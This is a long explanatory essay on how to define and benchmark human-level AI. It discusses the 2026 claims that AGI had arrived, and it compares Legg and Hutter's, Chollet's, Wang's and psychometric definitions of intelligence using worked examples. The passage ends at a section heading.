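# Defining human-level intelligence and framing a benchmark for it that scientists, journalists and policymakers can share

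## The dispute over whether human-level AI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess or read X-rays. Researchers have used the term for about 25 years, and several of the largest AI companies have made AGI their goal, but they have never agreed on a definition. "Human-level" is also ambiguous, because whether a machine qualifies depends on the people, tasks and conditions that a speaker has in mind. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, published in Scientific American, Musser observed that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities.

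Two statements in September 2026 turned this into a public argument. On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train the model, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Neither man defined AGI or proposed a test for it. Other specialists objected within days, but not all to the same thing.

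### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman's position varied slightly with the setting. Stratechery recorded *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* before the launch and published it the day after. In the interview, he said that "we're into the AGI era now" but would not tie the change to one model. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

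At the briefing, Brockman came closer to naming Astra. Asked whether it could mark the arrival of AGI, he replied that "it might be about this model" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He had once expected a single big moment but now thought AGI had come in bits and pieces (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He told reporters that he left the decision to the reader, then said "I think we're there", according to the Washington Post, as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives a fuller wording, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and links to the Stratechery interview, but the transcript of that interview does not contain it. Brockman made the remark on the media call, where, Android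 Authority reported, he stopped short of declaring AGI on OpenAI's behalf.

So the claim was a personal opinion, and OpenAI as a company claimed less. At launch, its official account listed benchmark results and did not use the term, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Sources differ on whether Brockman gave a definition. The Next Web credits him with using one of OpenAI's own, "systems generally smarter than humans", but in Constantin's launch-day report that phrase appears in the reporter's sentence, just before the quotation from Brockman. AGI Society concluded that neither he nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The closest Brockman came to a criterion was computer use, the model's ability to operate ordinary software as a person does, which Forlini reports he saw as a possible start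 of the AGI era. This criterion explains why Astra impressed him but doesn't establish which failures would disqualify a model.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wrote, "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years" (o1 was an OpenAI model from 2024), and added, "AGI has arrived." PYMNTS quoted him under a weaker headline, *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he had already made an AGI claim in March, pointing to the success of the agent software OpenClaw. On Nvidia's summer earnings call, he had dismissed the milestone as senseless because AGI already existed for certain tasks. On most definitions, "AGI for certain tasks" is close to a contradiction, since the G stands for "general". It is hard to find one meaning of the term that fits all three statements.

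### Disagreements about the system, the word and the consequences

The reactions mixed up three questions: what Astra can do, what "AGI" means, and what should happen if the term applies to Astra. These questions need different kinds of answers, but people often argue about one using the terms of another.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, a prediction that anyone with access to the model and a child of that age can test. Fried questioned how well Astra would handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors. More testing would settle much of this, but results can depend on the test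 setup. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, published two very different scores for the same model, depending on the harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test.

No amount of testing would settle other disagreements. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. He separates generality from level: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate yet general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness does not consider the same technology general. In his view, a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet or use vast computing power for simple queries; it would learn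 better than people do from far less reading. Agüera y Arcas judges a system by what it can do, while Bach also considers how it acquired its abilities, so their disagreement does not depend on any fact about Astra that only one of them knows.

A similar disagreement, over what counts as learning rather than over the facts, appears in Brockman's interview with Stratechery. The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously, and noted that current agents get by on writing things down. Brockman agreed that agents work this way and thought it worked remarkably well. He considered it a detail whether memory sits in the model's internal parameters or in a scratchpad of notes, so long as the system learns from its user and adapts.

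The dispute is also about consequences. On the day of Huang's post, in which he promised 400,000 more processors, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki argued that no laboratory had solved alignment (making systems act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. The Next Web read the two texts as describing the same model from opposite perspectives. Huang and Pachocki would still differ if neither used the term "AGI". Investors seem to have drawn no consequences from the claim, and in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) set out to explain why they did not care.

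Objections tend to combine a claim about the system with a claim about what AGI means. Walsh's prediction concerns the system, but it matters only if AGI requires matching *all* human capabilities, a standard Brockman never accepted. Brockman could concede Walsh's point about every one of the eight-year-old's tasks and keep his opinion. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made the term popular, told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is not an objection if AGI means equalling a capable person, since that doesn't require doing anything a human cannot. The lack of a creative spark is an objection only if the definition of AGI requires one.

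Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement construct is stable enough to judge the matter. Her reason is a good one, but it better supports the conclusion that nobody can say whether Astra has achieved AGI. It weakens a confident denial as much as it weakens Brockman's claim.

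### Construct, operational definition, benchmark and threshold

Johnson's word "construct" comes from the study of testing. It is one of four terms that make the dispute easier to analyze, and all four apply when a fire service hires.

A construct is a quality that people cannot observe directly, so they infer it from what they can observe. Physical fitness is a construct because the fire service can see how an applicant runs, climbs and carries, but not her fitness itself. Intelligence and reasoning are also constructs.

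An operational definition states the procedure that decides whether a term applies. The service might count an applicant as "fit" if she reaches a set level in a timed shuttle run. That rule settles which applicants are fit for the service's purposes, even if people still disagree about what fitness really is.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare candidates. Here the benchmark is the shuttle run, with the same distance and timing for everyone. A threshold is the lowest result that counts as a pass, which here is the level of the run below which the service turns an applicant away.

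Each of these can go wrong separately. The run may miss part of the construct, so a fast runner who cannot lift a hose passes. The service may set the threshold too low, or one examiner may let applicants wear better shoes. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion people draw about the underlying quality.

Brockman told Stratechery how much Alan Turing's 1950 paper had struck him when he was learning to program. Turing found "intelligent" too poorly defined to argue about, so he proposed a test: if a person in conversation cannot tell the machine from another human, the machine counts as intelligent. The test may have faults, but a machine can fail it. In the same interview, Brockman called AGI an "almost blurry thing" of which people have their own definitions. The "threshold" he expected a model to cross has no defined measure to show whether a model has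 crossed it.

In OpenAI's launch post, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that Astra had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation also announced that it was not claiming Astra is AGI. These positions are consistent because ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system works out new situations, which Walsh called a very specific part of AGI. Matching humans on that part does not establish that a system matches them overall.

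OpenAI's written definitions have the opposite defect: they are broad and come without a procedure. Its charter describes AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Johnson objected, in Information Age, that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She also asked of the company's other version, "generally smarter than humans", which humans it meant, smarter at what, and with which tools. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out that the launch omitted one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work, the charter's own criterion for AGI.

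OpenAI can define a working threshold for a capability. At the same launch, it classed Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that links a model's risks to precautions. According to Fried, a model meets the criterion if it can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Because of this classification, OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Outsiders can dispute where OpenAI set the threshold or how it judged the evidence, because the criterion is stated. OpenAI gave no such threshold for AGI, and nothing in the release depended on whether Astra counted as AGI.

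### How a research term became a corporate one

Neither of the two people who coined the term "artificial general intelligence" was trying to write a test. The earliest known use is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud was worried about weapons and the balance of power, and he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. The phrase did not catch on. Around 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently and suggested it to Goertzel as the title for a book about machines with broad abilities. The title was meant to contrast these machines with the narrow, single-purpose programs that then made up most of the field.

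Goertzel told Musser that in the lean years of the 1990s, people took anyone who talked about building real thinking machines for "a nutcase". A small group who wanted the field to be ambitious again adopted the term AGI, and eventually had their own society, journal and conference series. Peter Voss, another early member, remembers the working definition as software that could learn, and reliably do, any mental task within the reach of "a competent human". Fortune (2025), which reported his account, noted a weakness in this definition, which is that somebody has to decide who is a competent human. Other researchers later used the same term for a much harder standard, matching any human expert at all tasks.

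Companies then adopted the term for their own purposes. OpenAI began in late 2015 with the mission of developing AGI for the benefit of all, and its charter moved the comparison from cognitive tasks to paid work. For some years the term also had contractual force through OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft, but that had ended by the time of Astra. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler concluded that AGI is now a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently used almost the same words on a podcast.

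The industry's willingness to use the term "AGI" has changed, and so has the term's popular meaning. In August 2025 Fortune reported that the industry was avoiding it amid worries about the pace of progress; a year later the president of OpenAI was welcoming reporters to the AGI era. In popular use, the term now often means something more advanced than human-level AI. Goertzel's generation treated human level as an arbitrary point on the way to superintelligence, which was a separate and later stage, but Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine is conscious.

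By October Altman was referring to the later stage by name. In Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese condensation of an interview with Politico, he calls "superintelligence" a more accurate term than "artificial intelligence", though one that sounds no gentler, and predicts that most people will keep saying "AI". In the same interview he favoured restrictions and testing requirements for frontier models and no licensing for models a generation or two behind. These rules need neither term, because they depend on how a model compares with its competitors rather than with people.

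## What the main definitions of intelligence count

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Shane Legg suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter is a computer scientist who works on the mathematics of ideal learning machines. On the surface, the definitions have little in common. The psychologist E. G. Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. H. Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity", and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called it "the ability to solve hard problems".

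Legg and Hutter found three features that recur in definitions of intelligence. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into one definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition doesn't mention learning or understanding because, they argued, an agent needs both to succeed in many environments.

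This summary is fair but not neutral. Hutter had already described a mathematically ideal agent called AIXI, and he and Legg had published a measure of intelligence derived from it before the collection appeared. People with another theory might have kept other features. One definition on the list includes "knowledge possessed" and another includes social value, but the common core includes neither. Legg and Hutter themselves thought it difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively correct.

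Definitions can also share a phrase but count different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what each treats as an achievement. Two definitions that both say "human-level" belong to different families if one counts completed tasks and the other counts how efficiently a system learns. Definitions of intelligence can be sorted the same way, and the four families below count reward, learning efficiency, adaptation under limits, and a pattern in the differences between people.

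### Success at goals across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their one-sentence definition into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, and the coins and payout rule are the environment. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess. Almost any game, problem or test can be described this way.

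The agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where:

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far, whatever goes on inside it.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
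- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine". The reference machine is a universal computer and works, in effect, as a choice of programming language.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is what Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

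There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight to build in Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and continues with 58. An environment's weight depends on how complex it is to describe, not on how hard it is. An intricate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy.

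In a hypothetical example, two agents are scored in three environments. Agent A is excellent in one and poor in the other two, while agent B is middling in all three.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| B's expected reward | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | | |
| Weights if K = 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
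| Weights if K = 3, 2, 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.2625 | 0.5125 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and B scores 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.475, so A ranks as more intelligent. With the second set, B scores almost twice as high as A, although both agents and the rewards they earn in each environment are unchanged.

The second set of weights could come from a different reference machine on which environment 3 has the short description. Switching machines changes any K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. Mathematicians can usually ignore that constant when they study the complexity of long strings. It is harder to ignore in a weighted sum, because each one-bit change in K doubles or halves a weight, and the second set of weights in the example required no change larger than two bits.

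Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They used AIXI, an agent that by construction gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. They changed the measure's machine to give nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward. AIXI's score can then be made as close to zero as one likes, while other agents score close to 1.

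The same trick can also raise a policy's score. For any policy that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing, one can choose a machine that puts a large weight on an environment that gives no further reward to an agent once it departs from that policy. On a suitable machine, doing nothing scores as close as one likes to the best score available. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective" without some natural choice of machine, and nobody had found one. One earlier attempt to single out the natural machines mathematically had failed. Requiring a short translation to some trusted machine still leaves the trusted machine to be chosen. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, thought a rule such as taking the machine with the fewest internal states might help.

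Leike and Hutter call these rigged machines unnatural, and nobody would adopt one on purpose, so the result doesn't show that every reasonable version of the measure would give silly rankings. But the three-environment case involved no rigging. When two agents have different strengths, a modest change in the weights can decide which one scores higher, and choosing a reference machine means choosing how much each environment counts.

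A more practical problem is that no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the original measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. It defines the construct precisely but provides no practical test, as if the fire service had defined fitness without choosing a shuttle run to measure it. Legg and Hutter defended defining intelligence before devising tests for it by comparing it with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, and then test for as many regularities as they can. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular list of tests, somebody could build a patterned sequence that passes them all.

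The formula also does not refer to people. Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses, so they wondered whether some learning algorithms might do better than people over the full range of environments. A "human-level" score on this measure would be whatever people scored, which might not be high.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

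A system with enough practice data, or enough knowledge built in by engineers, can become very good at a task and still fail when the task changes slightly. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) with the example of OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

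He therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and corrected it for what the system already contained, how much it practised, and how far the test departs from the practice. His formula, for a system that has to reach a set level of skill on each task, is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

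- $T$ is a task, and the average runs over all tasks in the chosen scope. $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value that the evaluator places on solving it.
- $C$ is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback that the system meets in training, and $P_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that gets there half the time loses marks.
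- $GD$ is generalization difficulty. Take the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training, add whatever the system contained at the start, and ask what share of an adequate solution is still missing. The answer lies between 0 and 1.
- $P$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that was in the system before training began.
- $E$ is experience, the relevant information in the training that was new to the system, added up step by step.

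Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty ($GD$) with points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. The simplest rule that fits them is "true if greater than zero". The test point is −0.1, whose correct label is true, so the simple rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. When the simplest solution to the training data also passes the test, $GD$ is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system does.

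Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2 (the numbers are again invented). The first needs experience worth 0.3, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second needs experience worth 0.8, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. By this measure, the second system is half as intelligent as the first on that task, although both now perform it equally well.

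Chollet deliberately penalises slow learners. If one system learns everything useful in the first ten steps of a course and another needs all hundred, he counts ten steps of experience for the first and a hundred for the second. The obvious objection is that a slow learner may end up just as able as a fast one, and someone who hires them afterwards could not tell them apart. Chollet treats the highest skill a system can ever reach as a separate quantity, which he calls its potential. He thinks a fair comparison fixes a level of skill that both systems can reach and looks at which needed less experience to reach it.

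So Chollet can agree that the slow learner is equally able but deny that ability is intelligence. Learning efficiency is the better guide when tasks keep changing, because the slow learner will fall behind at every change. When the task stays the same, it hardly matters how the system acquired its ability, particularly for software, because a developer who has trained one copy can run as many as the hardware allows. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet himself wanted a definition that researchers could act on, and did not claim to have found the one true definition.

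Chollet's formula measures only how efficiently a system uses information. A system that learned from three examples would do very well even if it used a power station's output for a month to do so. Chollet mentions that an evaluator could also account for computation, time, energy and risk. Bach complained about both the training data and the computing power that today's models use, but Chollet's formula includes only the data.

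Chollet's measure has some of the same weaknesses as Legg and Hutter's. Its difficulty, priors and experience are all ratios of program lengths, so nobody can compute them exactly, and they depend somewhat on the reference machine. Somebody also has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet makes that choice openly. He rejects measuring all minds on one absolute scale and says that a test of general AI should use the range of tasks that people can learn. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are nearly optimal at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but at finding the *longest* route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write. His own benchmark, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, uses small visual puzzles that require only basic notions such as objects and counting.

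### Adaptation with limited resources

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under this definition, a system is intelligent if it improves while lacking some of the knowledge and computing resources it needs. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) judged definitions by their closeness to common usage, sharpness of boundary, usefulness for research, and simplicity.

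Legg and Hutter had objected to an earlier version of this. They said that mentioning limited resources is superfluous if resources are always limited and wrong if they are not, because it would be odd to deny that an extremely powerful new computer was intelligent just because it had plenty of resources. They added that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not count as more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller.

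Wang's definition makes scarce resources a condition under which the system works. It doesn't divide achievement by brain size, so the point about the rat doesn't count against it. In reply to the rest of the objection, *A General Theory of Intelligence* argues that systems with and without resource limits have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system does not necessarily turn into the unlimited one as its resources grow. AIXI is a reasonable example of the difference. It considers every computable environment and every possible future, which no physical machine could do. A system with a deadline needs ways of deciding what to ignore, and studying AIXI may not reveal them.

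Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University builds on Wang in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), arguing that Legg, Hutter and Chollet all mistakenly treat intelligence as a property of software. Software needs hardware to produce behaviour, and whether that behaviour succeeds depends on the environment, which includes the people who judge it. Changing the hardware or the judges can turn a success into a failure without any change to the program, so Bennett considers claims about the program alone pointless. The ARC Prize Foundation's two published scores for one model under different harnesses are a mild example of the same effect.

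His alternative compares whole systems by the tasks they can complete. System A is more adaptable than system B if it completes every task that B completes and some others. He takes this to cover how much data and energy a system needs. The comparison needs no weights, but it often cannot rank two systems. If one system can cook and drive and another can drive and translate, neither is more adaptable. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the general point that being able to compare some things does not mean that one can measure them, because some pairs may have no order and there may be no natural unit.

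Bennett's standard for AGI is an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist does. It would have to choose which questions to pursue, plan and run useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance seeking new knowledge against using what it already has. This is easier to picture than a sum over all computable environments. It is also demanding, because many intelligent people could not do a scientist's job, and a system could match them without meeting Bennett's standard.

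### The factor behind correlated test scores

Psychologists instead arrived at the idea of "general intelligence" by testing people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that one hidden quantity, g, underlies performance on all of them (summarised in Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

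To estimate g, researchers give a range of tests to many people and calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates. They then find the single weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between people, typically 40 to 60 percent. This result recurs across populations and sets of tests, and g factors from independently built sets have correlated above 0.95 with each other. g also helps predict educational attainment, job performance and health.

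The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model (CHC) includes some of what a single number leaves out. Raymond Cattell separated fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized ability, the knowledge and skill they have built up. An adolescent may match an adult on fluid ability but have much less crystallized ability. John Carroll later surveyed many studies and arranged human abilities in three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge below it, and narrow abilities at the bottom. In this model, a person can have a high g and also an unusual gift for music.

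Psychologists disagree about why g appears. Some think it is a real cause, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others accept the statistics but deny that any single thing produces them. Each test may draw on many small mental processes, so that any two tests share some of them. Or abilities may help one another to develop, as when a child who reads well finds it easier to learn history. Either process would produce positive correlations without a general ability, and g would then summarise test results without causing them.

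A correlation between tests describes a group of test-takers who differ from one another, so a single AI system that takes ten tests produces ten scores but no correlations. If everyone in a group had identical scores, researchers could extract no g from the group, however high those scores were. The correlations would also stay the same if everyone improved by twenty points on every test. People who ask whether an AI system is general usually mean how many abilities it has, but according to Krakauer, general intelligence in psychology describes correlations between abilities "and not simply the number of abilities".

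A tester can still place a newcomer on the human scale by applying the weights from a human sample to the newcomer's scores. This is reasonable for another person, who probably got those scores in much the same way as the people in the sample. Chollet uses chess to show why it may fail for a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it very well must have learned it using abilities that also help with other tasks, but a program can play chess without any of those abilities. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about IQ tests, which a machine could pass respectably using special routines for common question types while being almost useless at anything else.

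Replacing the human sample with a sample of AI models does not help much either. Developers design new models to improve on earlier ones, train them on overlapping text and optimise them for known benchmarks, so their scores could rise together without any shared ability to reason.

CHC is still useful as a list of abilities worth testing in a system. But it is based on how people differ from one another, so it may miss abilities that all healthy adults have to much the same degree, such as recognising a chair from an odd angle. Psychologists can't measure differences between people with a test that everybody passes.

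### Four hard cases

The definitions are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same four hypothetical cases. The first is a calculator that does only arithmetic. The second is a chess engine that plays better than any human but does not learn. The third, the expert, is a doctor who has kept all her medical skill but, after an injury, cannot form new long-term memories. The fourth, the quick learner, is a bright twelve-year-old with almost no schooling.

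| | Reward across environments | Learning efficiency | Adaptation under limits | Human test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Very low | None | No | Not meaningful |
| Chess engine | Very low, despite top marks in chess | None for the engine itself | No | Not meaningful |
| Expert who cannot learn | Some credit for present skills | Little or none now | Little or none now | Possibly high, with a dip in memory |
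| Quick learner who knows little | High if early mistakes are cheap | High | Yes | Strong on fluid tests, weak on knowledge |

The calculator is an easy case because its abilities are all built in, it never adapts, and it earns reward outside arithmetic only by luck. It would do extremely well on the arithmetic section of a human test, but that mainly shows that the section measures something in people that it does not measure in calculators.

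Legg and Hutter applied their definition to Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its expected reward in chess is very high, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else. They rank it below a crude learner that just keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. Chollet attributes the intelligence to Deep Blue's engineers and treats the machine as its product. For a modern engine that learns by playing against itself, his definition assesses the training process, whose score is lowered by the enormous amount of practice in the denominator. An engine on a clock meets Wang's condition of working with limited resources, since it cannot examine every line of play, but it fails his definition because it does not adapt.

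The definitions disagree about the expert doctor, who has kept her skills but can't remember what happened an hour ago. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, she scores well where her present skills earn reward and poorly where success depends on that memory. Chollet would say that her skill is a product of past intelligence and that little of the process that produced it is left. A strict reading of Wang gives much the same answer, though few people would say that she had stopped being an intelligent doctor. Crosby and Shevlin, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggest that success at tasks should count for somewhat more, partly because that is how people use the word "intelligent" for human experts. Her injury might barely affect her scores on standard intelligence tests because, as Legg and Hutter point out, most of them are static. They check what a person knows and how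 she handles one-off problems, but don't directly test whether she can learn from feedback over time.

The same static tests can underrate the twelve-year-old, who may learn very fast but have little to show for it yet. Puzzles made of abstract shapes help, since they need no schooling. Chollet's measure suits the child best, because it measures skill gained per unit of knowledge and practice. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, the child's score depends on when rewards are earned. They compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every round. The first agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads by about 936 to 900 after 1,000. In their formula, each environment sets how much early reward counts, so a quick learner does well in environments that give later rewards enough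 weight and badly in those where the first mistake loses much of the available reward.

Aguilera Briones ran a similar comparison on AI, using the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on performance supported the claim, but those based on human psychology or skill acquisition did not. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the sources date from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems might get different verdicts. The definitions would still disagree about any system that performs better than it learns.

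Brockman's exchange with Stratechery about continuous learning concerns the same difference. A language model whose internal parameters no longer change resembles the doctor, because it has a great deal of skill but keeps nothing from one job to the next. If it can write notes and read them later, the model and its notebook together may behave more like the twelve-year-old. Whether such a system learns then depends on whether the notebook counts as part of it. Including or excluding the notebook can reverse the conclusion reached about the same software under Chollet's or Wang's definition.

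## Whether test performance is enough to show intelligence

People rarely apply any of these definitions to one another. They decide that a new colleague is intelligent after hearing her talk and watching her work, without a formula or a theory of her brain. In a 2026 Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and linguist Leon Bergen argued that this everyday method is good enough for machines too, and that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) pass.

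### The argument from behaviour

Their case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. We recognise it in other people from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current language models behave in the ways that lead us to credit people with general intelligence.

Therefore, current language models have general intelligence.

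Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means covering several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means performing strongly in them. They use clear cases to establish what counts as "enough", such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They do not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mechanism or superhuman ability.

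In UC San Diego's account of the argument, Erika Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The first, the "Turing-test level", covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert level, includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third, the superhuman level, requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. According to the argument, the best models had reached the first two tiers by early 2026, and few people ever reach the third.

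Alfredo Vannacci, a critic of Chen and colleagues, points out in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* that inferring intelligence from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation. If someone keeps solving new problems in many fields, intelligence explains it better than luck does. The strength of this inference depends on how weak the rival explanations are, and most objections to Chen and colleagues propose a rival explanation.

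One objection to the premise about people is that they may not have *general* intelligence either. Chen and colleagues call this view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI, according to a passage quoted in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so that the answer to the question in the Nature article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. This doesn't refute the premise, because a collection of separate abilities could still be broad and deep, but it weakens any inference from observed abilities to unobserved ones. Intelligence in a model's mathematics would be a good reason to expect it in the model's planning if intelligence were a single thing, but if it is a collection of abilities, somebody has to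 test the planning separately.

### The experiment with GPT-4.5

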